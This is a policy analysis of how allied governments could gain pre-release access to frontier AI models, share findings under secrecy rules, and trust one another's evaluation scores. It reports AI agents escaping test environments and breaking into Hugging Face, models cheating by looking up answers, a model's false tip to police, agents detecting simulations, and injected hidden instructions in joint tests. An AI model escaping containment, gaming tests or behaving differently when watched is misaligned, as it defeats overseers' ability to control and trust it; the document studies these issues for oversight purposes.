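The group could also test unreleased models if their makers cooperate. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada are obvious candidates, since both have signed the Paris Call and neither is American. American developers have often cooperated too. The British institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that its pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Reuters reported that in April the institute evaluated Mythos, a model that Anthropic had opened only to selected organisations.

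That leaves the unreleased models of American companies that refuse access, or whose government asks them to refuse it. The September request to withhold models from the British institute was to last until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure first, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes a simpler explanation, "Because they're American companies," in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

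Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the hold at 17 days. That is short, but long enough for a company to finish its checks and release a model. Washington was not the only obstacle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

More money would not have helped Britain in September, because its institute already had the staff and tools and had worked with both companies before. Testers without access to models before release also miss some of the riskiest ones. One of the two models that broke into Hugging Face in July was unreleased, so a group that waited for models to go on sale could not have examined it before the break-in. Only a developer's consent or a law can secure early access, and outside the United States the EU has the most relevant law.

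Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the British institute should depend less on early access. They want it to help private British testing firms grow, and to work on problems such as verification (ways to check that a developer is doing what it claims) and tracing what AI agents do. They think the institute could be an honest broker, partly because it does not belong to either AI superpower. This seems a sensible use of its staff, but a minister could not learn from this work whether a model due out next month is dangerous.

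### Duplicated work, and the risk of losing Washington

CEPA warns that if every government develops its own standards, companies could face a patchwork of overlapping tests. The complaint is partly about cost, but overlap also affects access, because a developer asked to host five teams of foreign testers before a release may well pick one or turn them all away. Some repetition is useful, because a second team can catch the first team's mistakes. The best answer is probably for several institutes to make one request and divide the work. The plans for coordinated evaluations and a standard format for results are both steps toward this, though neither has got very far.

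Leicht makes a more basic objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He calls the idea that middle powers can substantially influence frontier development in the United States and China "untenable in the world as it is today". He thinks they should prepare for the technology's effects on them, for instance by becoming more resilient to misuse. He may be right about influence, but a country that wants to protect its power grid from AI-assisted attacks has to know what current models can do. His advice is therefore also a reason to test models, though a weaker reason to insist on access to them before release.

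Chatham House also makes a case for the opposite strategy. It argues that many middle powers would do best to align fully with one superpower in return for guaranteed access, security and lower costs. This may be true for a small country with no institute. The weak point is the guarantee, since the June order cut off close American allies along with everyone else.

The risk of driving the United States away is harder to answer. Washington could see an independent group as a rival and ask developers to stop cooperating with it, which would leave the group's members knowing less than they do now. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, wants Britain to use its G20 presidency to seek global guardrails, but believes it needs both the United States and China on board. The White House's worry in September was also reasonable in itself. If a model can find flaws in software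 that American agencies use, those agencies will want to fix the flaws before more people learn about them.

Supporters can reply that Britain had stayed dependent on Washington and been about as close and careful a partner as it could ask for, and the hold happened anyway. Bessent's presence in Paris also suggests that the United States is willing to talk to such a group, even if it won't sign. Neither point shows how Washington would react to a group that published results it disliked, because no such group has done so. Allies could lower the risk by offering American agencies the first look at new models for a fixed number of days, after which developers would be free to share them. Washington would get time to secure its own systems, and the allies would know when they could get access.

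## Who may test a model before release, and who may see the findings

Letting American agencies examine a new model first helps the allies only if someone then lets the allies examine it too. Among the G7's members, only the EU has anything like a legal right to examine new models, and lawyers disagree about how far that right goes.

People disagree about whether developers' goodwill gives governments enough access to models or whether governments need a law. In late 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, although no statute required either company to agree, and people who trust goodwill can cite this as evidence. Supporters of a law can cite September 2026, when Anthropic withheld a new model from the British institute.

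### Voluntary access in Washington and London

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A developer can withdraw from these agreements or their British counterparts, or interpret them narrowly, without breaking any law.

The executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second American route for testing models before release. Roll Call (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA are to develop benchmarks for deciding which models qualify. The NSA's director then decides whether a particular model is a "covered frontier model", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. A developer may ask for that decision, give the government access to the model for up to 30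 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and choose those partners together with the agencies. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the government's access comes with protections for the company's confidential information and intellectual property.

The developer may also choose to do none of this. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause saying that nothing in that part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

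The benchmarks measure advanced cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking but good at helping someone grow a pathogen might never count as covered. The benchmarking is also classified. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, warns that developers may learn little about how the government judged their models, have few ways to contest the result, and cannot count on an answer by any particular date. An allied government such as Japan's has no obvious claim to a result that even the developer may not see.

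Policymaking has been just as closed. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, while lawmakers attacked an "ad-hoc" strategy. Conner notes that outsiders do not know who has access to the unpublished framework.

Companies cooperate with Washington partly because the Commerce Department can bring back the export controls it used in June, and because large technology firms want to keep their federal contracts. Britain has no comparable leverage over American companies, so a developer takes a much smaller risk by refusing the British, even though both governments call their arrangements voluntary.

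### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

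The companies set no dates until 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that nobody has set a deadline for the auditors to finish.

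The controls look like a response to the summer's incidents. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House's aim "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes the break-in at Hugging Face fairly well. An auditor who stays for months and reads a company's logs might also find failures that a visiting government tester would miss.

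But the company hires the auditor, and the standards are internal. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole and asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on auditors would be good for business, but the question is fair. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, raises a similar doubt about whether Anthropic's way of admitting independent evaluators will produce meaningful oversight.

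A more basic problem for allies is that none of the accord's commitments, which the White House announced on 3 December, would send an auditor's findings to a foreign government or give any government a model to test. A simple improvement would be for each company to let its auditor send a summary of the findings to AI institutes that sign a confidentiality agreement. The institutes would then at least learn which controls had failed.

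### What the EU can demand

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can start by asking a developer for documents. If these do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, one that could do serious harm across the EU), its AI Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can request access through the model's programming interface or by other technical means, including source code.

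The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission uses these powers when something seems wrong or the paperwork is inadequate, but they do not let it routinely examine every new model.

Their first serious trial concerns agents that got out of test environments and hacked other systems, in incidents that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed. By mid-October the Commission had asked the two companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

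Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover this kind of testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development that a company carries out before it puts a model on the market or into service. OpenAI's July test, which involved an unreleased model and ended in the Hugging Face break-in, is close to what the exclusion describes.

The Commission could reply that the same article keeps "testing in real-world conditions" within the law. Hugging Face is a real-world setting, although OpenAI had not planned a test there. Article 55 may be more useful to the Commission. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. A company that already sells such a model in Europe therefore arguably has to keep its experiments on that model under control too. This argument is weaker for the unreleased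 model, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before marketing them.

For an allied mechanism, the outcome matters more than any fine. If the exemption covers such tests, the EU's power over a new model begins roughly when the developer releases it, too late for pre-release testing. If the Commission wins, a developer that dislikes the result can still launch elsewhere first and keep the model out of Europe.

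### What evaluators can learn at each level of access

Suppose a government does get the right to test. What it can find out depends on what the developer hands over.

Evaluators who use the public interface can ask questions and set tasks as a customer would. They can judge what an ordinary user could do with the model and how well its safeguards withstand attempts to get around them. The security needs are modest, except that the evaluators' questions pass through the developer's servers. Those questions may be secret, for example if government biologists ask about a particular pathogen. A developer that kept them could also train its next model to do well on the test. The evaluators and the developer therefore have to agree on what the developer may record.

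Testing a version without safeguards shows how dangerous the model could be if someone removed or bypassed its protections. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and often add separate filters that block certain answers. Evaluators can ask for a copy that has little or no refusal training, with the filters off. This copy best allows them to judge how much the model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Because the copy is itself dangerous, the developer would want to know the name of everyone who uses it, keep it on isolated machines and log each session. A government might also require security clearances.

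Evaluators need a developer's internal records to assess a different set of risks. These records include logs of the developer's own tests, transcripts of agents working inside the company, and the safety team's reports. Evaluators use them to judge whether a model has slipped out of its developer's control, whether anyone noticed, and whether the company's public account leaves out bad results. The false tip to the Philadelphia police was in Anthropic's test logs for 72 days, and questioning the model probably would not have revealed it. Because these records contain trade secrets and sometimes personal data, a developer will probably insist on a secure reading room and a promise that no reader will join a competitor soon afterwards.

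The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Evaluators with the weights can run tests without the developer watching, train the model further to see how cheaply a thief could undo its safeguards, and study its internal workings for signs that it detects tests and behaves differently during them. They must also protect the weights from foreign spies, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Few AI institutes could promise that protection, and sending an American model's weights abroad might require the US government's permission. As a compromise, evaluators could run their own experiments on the developer's computers, where the weights would stay, but the developer could then see what they were looking for.

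An allied mechanism should probably ask developers for versions of their models without safeguards as a rule, and for internal records when there is reason to worry about control. It can study the weights of open-weight models, which are not secret. If it insisted on holding the weights of every closed model, developers would have a legitimate reason to refuse.

### Three reasons for keeping findings secret

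Most allies may learn nothing from a successful test, because the results may contain trade secrets. The developer will not want competitors to learn how it trained the model or built its filters. Commercial secrecy is the easiest kind to deal with, since the company can consent to sharing the results, officials can sign confidentiality agreements, and a report can often describe a danger without the commercial details.

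A government can also classify the results. Only people with the right clearance may then read them, which may exclude the engineers who would have to fix the model. According to Morrison Foerster's summary of the June order, American agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so the agencies decide who sees the findings.

Originator control, which requires the consent of whoever produced a secret before it is passed on, causes the most trouble for a group. A British official who holds an American secret may be unable even to tell a Canadian colleague that it exists. A joint report that draws on secrets from four governments needs consent from all four. Under the EU's rules on public access to documents, its institutions also may release a sensitive document only if the originator agrees.

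The rule exists because agencies share more when they know who will receive the information. Without it, the NSA might not tell anyone what it found. Intelligence services can soften the rule with what Americans call a tear line. A secret report includes a less detailed version below a line, which recipients can share more widely. For AI, that version might name the affected software and the remedy but omit the method of attack.

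### The encryption weaknesses of December 2026

A real case has since shown how such information is passed on. On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption, according to The Korea Herald's *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026).

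Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). They said researchers at each company had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

| When | Who learned | What they learned |
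|---|---|---|
| "In recent months" | US government | The weaknesses, from the companies |
| By 3 December, exact date unknown | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre | Enough to confirm that the discovery was new and valid |
| Date unknown | Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic | A briefing, contents unknown |
| 2 December | The public | Some encryption in use is affected |
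| 3 December | The public | Britain confirms the discovery and separates it from research Anthropic had just published |
| 5 December | The public | Two companies found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics |

The US government probably knew well before December. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, reports that Anthropic's AI cryptography research has been on hold since October and Google's since November, both at the NSA's request.

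*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. In an example of originator control, he said that questions about who had made the discovery, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office said it agreed with the NSA's assessment.

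Britain received the warning with enough detail to endorse it publicly. This is evidence that an ally can receive serious findings without a treaty or a board. But Britain is one of the United States' closest intelligence partners. Canada may have heard by the same route. It is unclear whether Japan, France, Germany or Italy, whose banks use the same encryption, heard anything before the public did.

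There is a good argument for the secrecy, since naming the weak algorithm would tell every hostile service where to look, and replacing encryption across the internet takes years. Sam Altman, whose company had made one of the discoveries, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide for itself "who sees what when".

*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes the harm that secrecy can cause. NIST, the agency responsible for America's civilian encryption standards, published one short statement that named no algorithm and did not seem to address the private disclosures. Experts who knew more were, as Soghoian understands it, sworn to secrecy. Others tried to infer the missing details from the NSA's guidance. Organisations that cannot tell which systems are at risk may rush to replace everything, which can bring down important services.

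Anthropic handled another finding differently that same week. On 30 November it published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, after showing the work to the US government and a group of outside cryptographers. Within days, independent experts had judged the attack interesting but no threat to encryption in use. Because it posed no practical threat, it was much safer to publish than the secret finding. Still, outsiders could check the lattice attack, whereas most allies have only the word of the NSA and a British official for the secret finding.

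The NSA is awkwardly placed to control who sees such findings, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. Soghoian asks whether the agency already knew of the weaknesses, a question that only people with access to classified information can answer. Reuters reports that the agency is considering a rule that would give it the first look at any significant AI finding in code-breaking, and another that would require American security clearances for sensitive work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or how widely they would apply. The United States normally grants clearances only to its own citizens, so a broad clearance rule could exclude allied testers and perhaps some of Google DeepMind's staff in London.

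An ally that found such a weakness in its own test would be the originator and could decide whom to warn. Allies therefore have a strong reason to want access to the model as well as a place on the briefing list.

### An imagined joint test, from notice to report

Suppose an American developer finishes a model in the spring of 2027. The American, British, Canadian and Japanese institutes and the EU's AI Office want to test it for four weeks before release, to see whether it could help someone attack a bank or make a pathogen.

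1. The developer tells the five bodies that the model is coming. No national law in the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan is known to require this, so it may stay silent there. The EU is different, at least for a model bound for its market: Article 52 of the AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission once a model passes a set amount of training computation. The notice does not entitle the Commission to a test.
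2. The developer asks the US government whether the model is "covered". It may skip this step. If it asks, the agencies have no deadline for replying, and they may request that foreign testers wait, as they did in September. The developer could lawfully ignore that request, but it could not ignore an export control.
3. The institutes ask for a version without safeguards. The developer may offer a week on the finished product instead, or admit one institute and turn away the rest. The Paris Call's qualified promise to support independent tests would not change this.
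4. The institutes divide the work and compare their questions. Britain may refuse to show Japan a biology test based on secret research. An official who handed it over without permission could be the one breaking the law.
5. Testing begins. Under a purely voluntary agreement the developer may close the accounts halfway through, for instance if it suspects a leak.
6. The British team discovers that the model can break into software that banks in all five places use. It tells the developer. Britain may then classify the finding and warn Washington but not Tokyo. If the American team makes the discovery, the United States has the same choice, and Britain may have to ask before it warns Canada.
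7. The institutes advise the developer to delay the release. It may go ahead anyway in the four countries outside the EU, unless a government there finds some other legal ground to stop it. The Commission could try to restrict the model in Europe, but the developer could challenge that in court.
8. The institutes write a joint report. Each government may withhold its own secrets and the developer may object to the release of its trade secrets. Allies outside the testing group have no right to a copy.

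The G7 could remove some of these refusals by agreement. Its members could set a fixed limit on Washington's first look and promise one another a tear-line version of every serious finding within, say, 48 hours. But an agreement between governments would not make the developer hand over the model, so the third step would still depend on the developer's consent or a new law.

### What would settle the dispute

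Both sides argue from a handful of cases, partly because the institutes do not seem to publish what access they requested and received. For every major release in 2027, the institutes could record the date of the request, the date access began, the level of access and any refusal. If allied institutes received nearly all the leading models in versions without safeguards, including one that Washington would have preferred to keep to itself, goodwill would look sufficient. A high average would not be enough, because a company that gave access to nine ordinary models but refused it for the tenth, most dangerous one would have shown why governments need a law.

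So far the evidence favours a law, because the September refusals came from a company with a long record of cooperation. An American law would help most, but the current administration's order rules out mandatory licensing. Publishing the American framework would immediately clarify whether developers are free to share unreleased models with foreign governments at all. If they are not, their willingness to work with allied institutes would make little difference.

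The European Commission's planned investigations could show whether the research exemption protects tests on unreleased models. A company the Commission ruled against would probably appeal, and the EU's courts could take years to reach a final ruling.

The United States warned Britain about the encryption weaknesses, but nobody has said how long Britain waited for the warning or which other allies received it. If the G7's members compared, even privately, the dates they first heard, they would know whether they already have a working channel for sharing findings or only Britain does.

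## Whether one government can rely on another's test results

Once allies share their findings, they have to decide whether to accept them without repeating the tests. This mutual recognition makes sense only if a second competent team would have reached roughly the same result. In late 2024, three AI institutes gave one model the same tests for the first time, and their scores differed.

### Why two competent teams get different scores

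A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for marking the answers. The evaluator also decides how to present each question, how long the model may work on it, which tools it may use and what counts as correct.

The most obvious choice testers make is how to prompt the model. One team may just ask the question, while another first shows the model some solved examples or tells it to reason step by step. Both approaches are valid, because a test can measure how the model performs in ordinary use or at its best.

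Evaluators also cap how much text a model may produce, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). A low cap can stop a model partway through its reasoning, before it gives an answer. Agents need a token budget for the whole job, and a larger one sometimes lets them finish harder tasks. They may also need tools, such as a way to run their own code.

The number of attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model solves a task one time in five. An evaluator who allows one attempt has a 20% chance of recording a success. If the evaluator allows ten attempts and counts one success as enough, the chance rises to 89%, because the model fails all ten only about 11% of the time (0.8^10). The 89% figure is a better guide to what a patient criminal could do, while the 20% figure is closer to what a customer would experience.

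Then someone has to mark the answers. A short program can check a sum if it looks for the answer in the right place. For open questions, evaluators use people or a second AI model, known as a judge, and these AI judges make mistakes that people would not. Language adds to the difficulty, since a model may refuse a request in English and comply in Telugu. The same answer can also be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

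Two teams may also be testing slightly different versions of a model. Companies that host models sometimes store the numbers inside them less precisely to save memory, which can make a model perform worse. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adds in *Best Practice*, guidance its members finished in July 2026, that answers can vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word.

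Models can also detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A team with a crude imitation of a bank's website might see better behaviour from the same model than a team with a convincing one. Some models cheat by looking up the answers, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face. If one institute allows internet access and another blocks it, their scores may measure different things.

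### The three joint exercises

The Network has published three joint exercises. They were mainly about how to test, and none involved testing a new model before its release.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests in different languages, with a separate cyber part | AI agents: fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking |
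| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in the language part | Unnamed; one closed and one open-weight agent for fraud and leaks, two open-weight ones for hacking |
| Languages | 14, on one benchmark | 10 | 9, for fraud and leaks |
| Leaders | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore, United Kingdom |
| Other members | Unspecified input | All had some role | All but the United States took part |

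In the pilot, the three leading institutes each tested Llama, an open-weight model from Meta, and their experts met weekly to compare notes. One benchmark was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight solved examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams used the same examples. Their scores still differed by more than five points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

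The teams shared their code and logs and read the model's answers together. They had set different limits on the length of the reasoning, and their programs extracted the final answers in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the British 94.8% and the American 96.4%.

On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes questions with no answer in the text, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. The US team gave the model detailed instructions and had it reason step by step, and it scored 82.7. With the UK team's basic instructions, it scored 73.3. With Singapore's basic instructions and four examples, it scored 77.5. No bug caused these differences. A government that received only one of these scores would have had a fair result but a poor idea of what the model could do with more help.

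*Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the February 2025 exercise, which tested two models in ten languages. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts that covered crime, privacy and intellectual property or used tricks to get around a model's safeguards. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests, with slightly different computing arrangements. On average, people judged 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The models usually did best in English, though not on privacy.

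The judge model was less reliable. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% of the answers in six of the ten languages. Often the judge had marked an answer as acceptable because it began with a warning, even though the model then gave the harmful advice.

Canada's testers ran into a different problem while marking the Cantonese answers. One prompt was meant to get the models to breach the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada on 1 January 2016, so reproducing the poem would not be a violation there. Two governments can therefore agree on what a model's answer says and still disagree about whether it is a violation.

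The July 2025 exercise was the largest and most difficult. In the part on fraud and leaks, members gave two agents 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to steal data. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger agent passed 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14% to 35%.

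Some of those passes had little to do with safety. The smaller agent scored eight points higher in Farsi than in English at resisting leaks of sensitive information. The Canadian testers suspected that it failed to finish the harmful task because it was worse at using the Farsi tools. They expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved. A foreign ministry that saw only the score would have concluded that the agent was safer in Farsi.

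The judge models did worse on agents than on conversations. The two models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The people sometimes disagreed with each other about the same run, for instance over whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor. In at least seven English runs, the agents seemed to detect that they were in a simulation. One made up an identity for a social security application while stating that such simulations should be used responsibly.

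In the hacking part, the British institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two models on a harder and an easier set of security puzzles, ten times each. They then changed one setting at a time, and many of the changes made little difference. The agents found ways around a missing tool, and doubling the budget from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. The choice of benchmark mattered most. The better model succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on the easier set and 11% on the harder one.

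Chance also affected the results. For about half the tasks in the easier set, each model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. Faulty tasks caused failures too. One prompt referred to encrypt.txt when the real file was encrypt.py, and four of ten attempts failed because of it.

The finding about the budget may already be out of date. Models in mid-2025 often repeated themselves without making progress when they had more time. The British institute found that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete was doubling every five months. If that has continued, the length has grown roughly tenfold since then, and tests with a cap that was generous in 2025 could now miss much of what models can do.

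A result can also easily change when it is written up. Seah and colleagues' statistical analysis finds that the first hacking model got worse at higher temperatures and the second did not, but their list of key findings reverses the two, and the British summary repeats the reversal. Canada's and France's chapters also give different English pass rates for the same agent, 57.1% and 60%, perhaps because they treated unclassifiable answers differently. These are small slips in a long and candid report. Outsiders could spot them because the Network published the details, but nobody could have done so from a two-page classified summary.

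### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses published reports to identify what each institute did. Singapore and the United Kingdom led and ran models in all three exercises. Australia ran them in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU each ran them in one. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs, but they translated tasks, marked answers and analysed results. Kenya also wrote ten new fraud tasks, which Singapore ran.

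Reports may omit some of the smaller participants' work, and Adan and colleagues cannot tell whether Canada chose its role. Even so, the record is awkward for Canada's government, which wants a board to evaluate models before release. An institute that doesn't run models itself can accept another's results, but it will struggle to tell when those results are wrong.

The United States kept some ties to the Network despite its absence in July 2025. The hacking tests used code from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the centre hosted the Network's members in San Diego that December. NIST, the centre's parent agency, said in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that the centre would go on advocating "for U.S. interests" in the Network. But the United States, which has the most important developers, has not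 taken part in a published joint exercise on agents, and Adan and colleagues found no further exercise of any kind by October 2026.

The closest thing to a joint test of a new frontier model was the American and British work on OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. US AISI, as the American centre was then called, and UK AISI ran what they described as "separate but complementary tests". Because they divided the work, the tests cannot show whether either institute would have confirmed the other's results.

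### When a gap between two scores is more than luck

Suppose two institutes test the same model on the same 200 tasks, and one reports a score of 40% and the other 52%. A government that receives both scores first needs to know whether chance could explain the difference.

The usual measure is the standard error, which is how far a score would typically move if the evaluators repeated the test with fresh tasks of the same kind. For a score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). Both scores here have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, and the standard error of the difference between them is √(3.5² + 3.5²), or about 5 points. The 12-point gap is nearly two and a half times that. Chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time, so the likely cause is the set-up.

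With only 50 tasks, each score has a standard error of about 7 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 10. Chance alone would produce a gap of at least 12 points more than one time in five, so the same two scores would be weak evidence of a real difference.

This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated. Because both institutes used the same tasks, they can compare their results more precisely by exchanging them task by task. Suppose 70 tasks were solved in both runs, another 10 only in the first institute's run, and another 34 only in the second's. The standard error of the difference then falls to about 3 points, and the institutes can read the transcripts for the 44 tasks on which their results differed. Allies therefore have good reason to share detailed logs as well as totals.

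The pilot's maths results look less settled by the same criterion. After the corrections, the American and British scores were still 1.6 points apart. If the published margins are standard errors, this gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it may have had another cause that was not found.

Suppose the allies have agreed that any model scoring 50% or more needs extra safeguards before release. The model would fall below that threshold in one institute's test and above it in the other's. An ally that saw only the 40% score would have no reason to suspect that the model needed the safeguards, because the usual 95% margin around that score runs from about 33% to 47%. That margin accounts for luck in the choice of tasks, but not for a weak prompt or a small budget.

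Averaging the scores would be a mistake. The 46% average would let the model through, but if the 52% is genuine, the model can do those tasks, and the lower score shows only that one team failed to get it to do them. The allies should use the higher score once they have ruled out cheating and lenient marking.

A shared threshold therefore needs a shared set-up, including the budget, the tools, the number of attempts and the marking rules. With those fixed, allies could accept clear results and repeat the tests that gave close ones. For example, they might accept a score of 15% or 85% but send anything between 35% and 65% to a second institute. The band has to be wide because prompts alone produced a gap of more than nine points on SQuAD.

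### The best practice document of July 2026

The Network's members launched their first best practice document, which covers part of such a set-up, in Seoul in July 2026. It builds on an American draft standard. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as guidance for third-party evaluators, which should make evaluations easier to compare.

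The document adds more specific advice to the general principles members had already agreed on. Evaluators should check that the tasks are neither too easy nor already in the model's training data, start with small runs and repeat each task. They should keep full logs and record the exact model version, the company hosting it and every setting. If a model marks the answers, they should compare a sample of its marks with human marks. They should also look for signs that the model being tested cheated or detected that it was in a test.

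Members say evaluators should always mark answers by the same rules but may vary prompts and settings between models, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. That is good advice for measuring each model at its best, but two honest institutes could follow it and still get the 40% and the 52%.

Members suggest setting aside separate tasks for the final score, so that evaluators don't tune their prompts to the questions they will report on. As a rule of thumb, they suggest starting with 70% to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20% to 30% for the final test. A benchmark of 200 tasks would then have only 40 to 60 for the final test, and as the example above shows, a 12-point gap means little with 50. More tasks would solve this problem, but expert-written tasks on pathogens or hacking are expensive.

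The larger limitation is that the document covers only automated tests of models with existing benchmarks. It leaves out tests of safeguards, tests of agents (though much of the advice applies to them), studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. These are the subjects allied governments worry about most. UK AISI says the members will turn to agents next.

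Members have also not settled whether cheaper versions of a test are good practice, or what a small institute should do first if it cannot do everything. Nobody can yet measure a model's awareness of being tested unless the model mentions it. In papers published around the launch, Singapore discussed how to test whole systems, and France's INESIA suggested starting with light tests tied to a specific decision. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about material such as biological or cyber test questions and ways around safeguards.

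Canada's exception is hard to avoid, but it complicates recognition of another government's test results. The tests whose results allies most want to rely on are also the ones whose questions the evaluator has the best reasons to withhold.

The document never mentions mutual recognition. It calls for evaluators to make their work comparable but gives governments no reason, let alone a duty, to accept the results. It does provide a common description of competent work, which any recognition agreement would need.

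### Chemical safety studies

Governments have long accepted each other's tests of chemicals. Regulators want to know whether a new pesticide is toxic before it goes on sale, but the studies are expensive and use many animals. Under the OECD's Mutual Acceptance of Data system, adopted in 1981, members must accept a study done properly in another member country. Several non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have also joined.

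A study qualifies if the laboratory follows an OECD test guideline and the OECD's Principles of Good Laboratory Practice. The guideline covers the experiment, such as how many animals to use and what to measure. Under the Principles, a named director takes responsibility for the study and approves a written plan before it starts. Separate quality assurance staff check the work, and the laboratory archives its raw data so an inspector can later reconstruct what happened.

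Rules of this kind came about because American officials discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested drugs and pesticides for many manufacturers, had made up some of its data. Each country in the OECD system now has inspectors who visit laboratories and audit studies, so regulators don't have to rely on a laboratory's word. Teams from other countries evaluate these inspection programmes. A regulator that doubts a foreign study can ask the authorities there to audit it.

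Before the OECD adopts a new test method, several laboratories usually try it on the same substances to see whether they get the same results. This takes years, which is acceptable because a chemical does not change in the meantime.

Countries accept the data and remain free to draw their own conclusions. Two regulators can read the same study, and one may ban the pesticide while the other allows it. This freedom probably made the agreement much easier to reach. The OECD estimates that the agreement saves over €300 million a year. An AI agreement could work the same way. Japan, for example, would accept the success rate found in a British test and decide for itself whether that rate was too dangerous.

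### Security products

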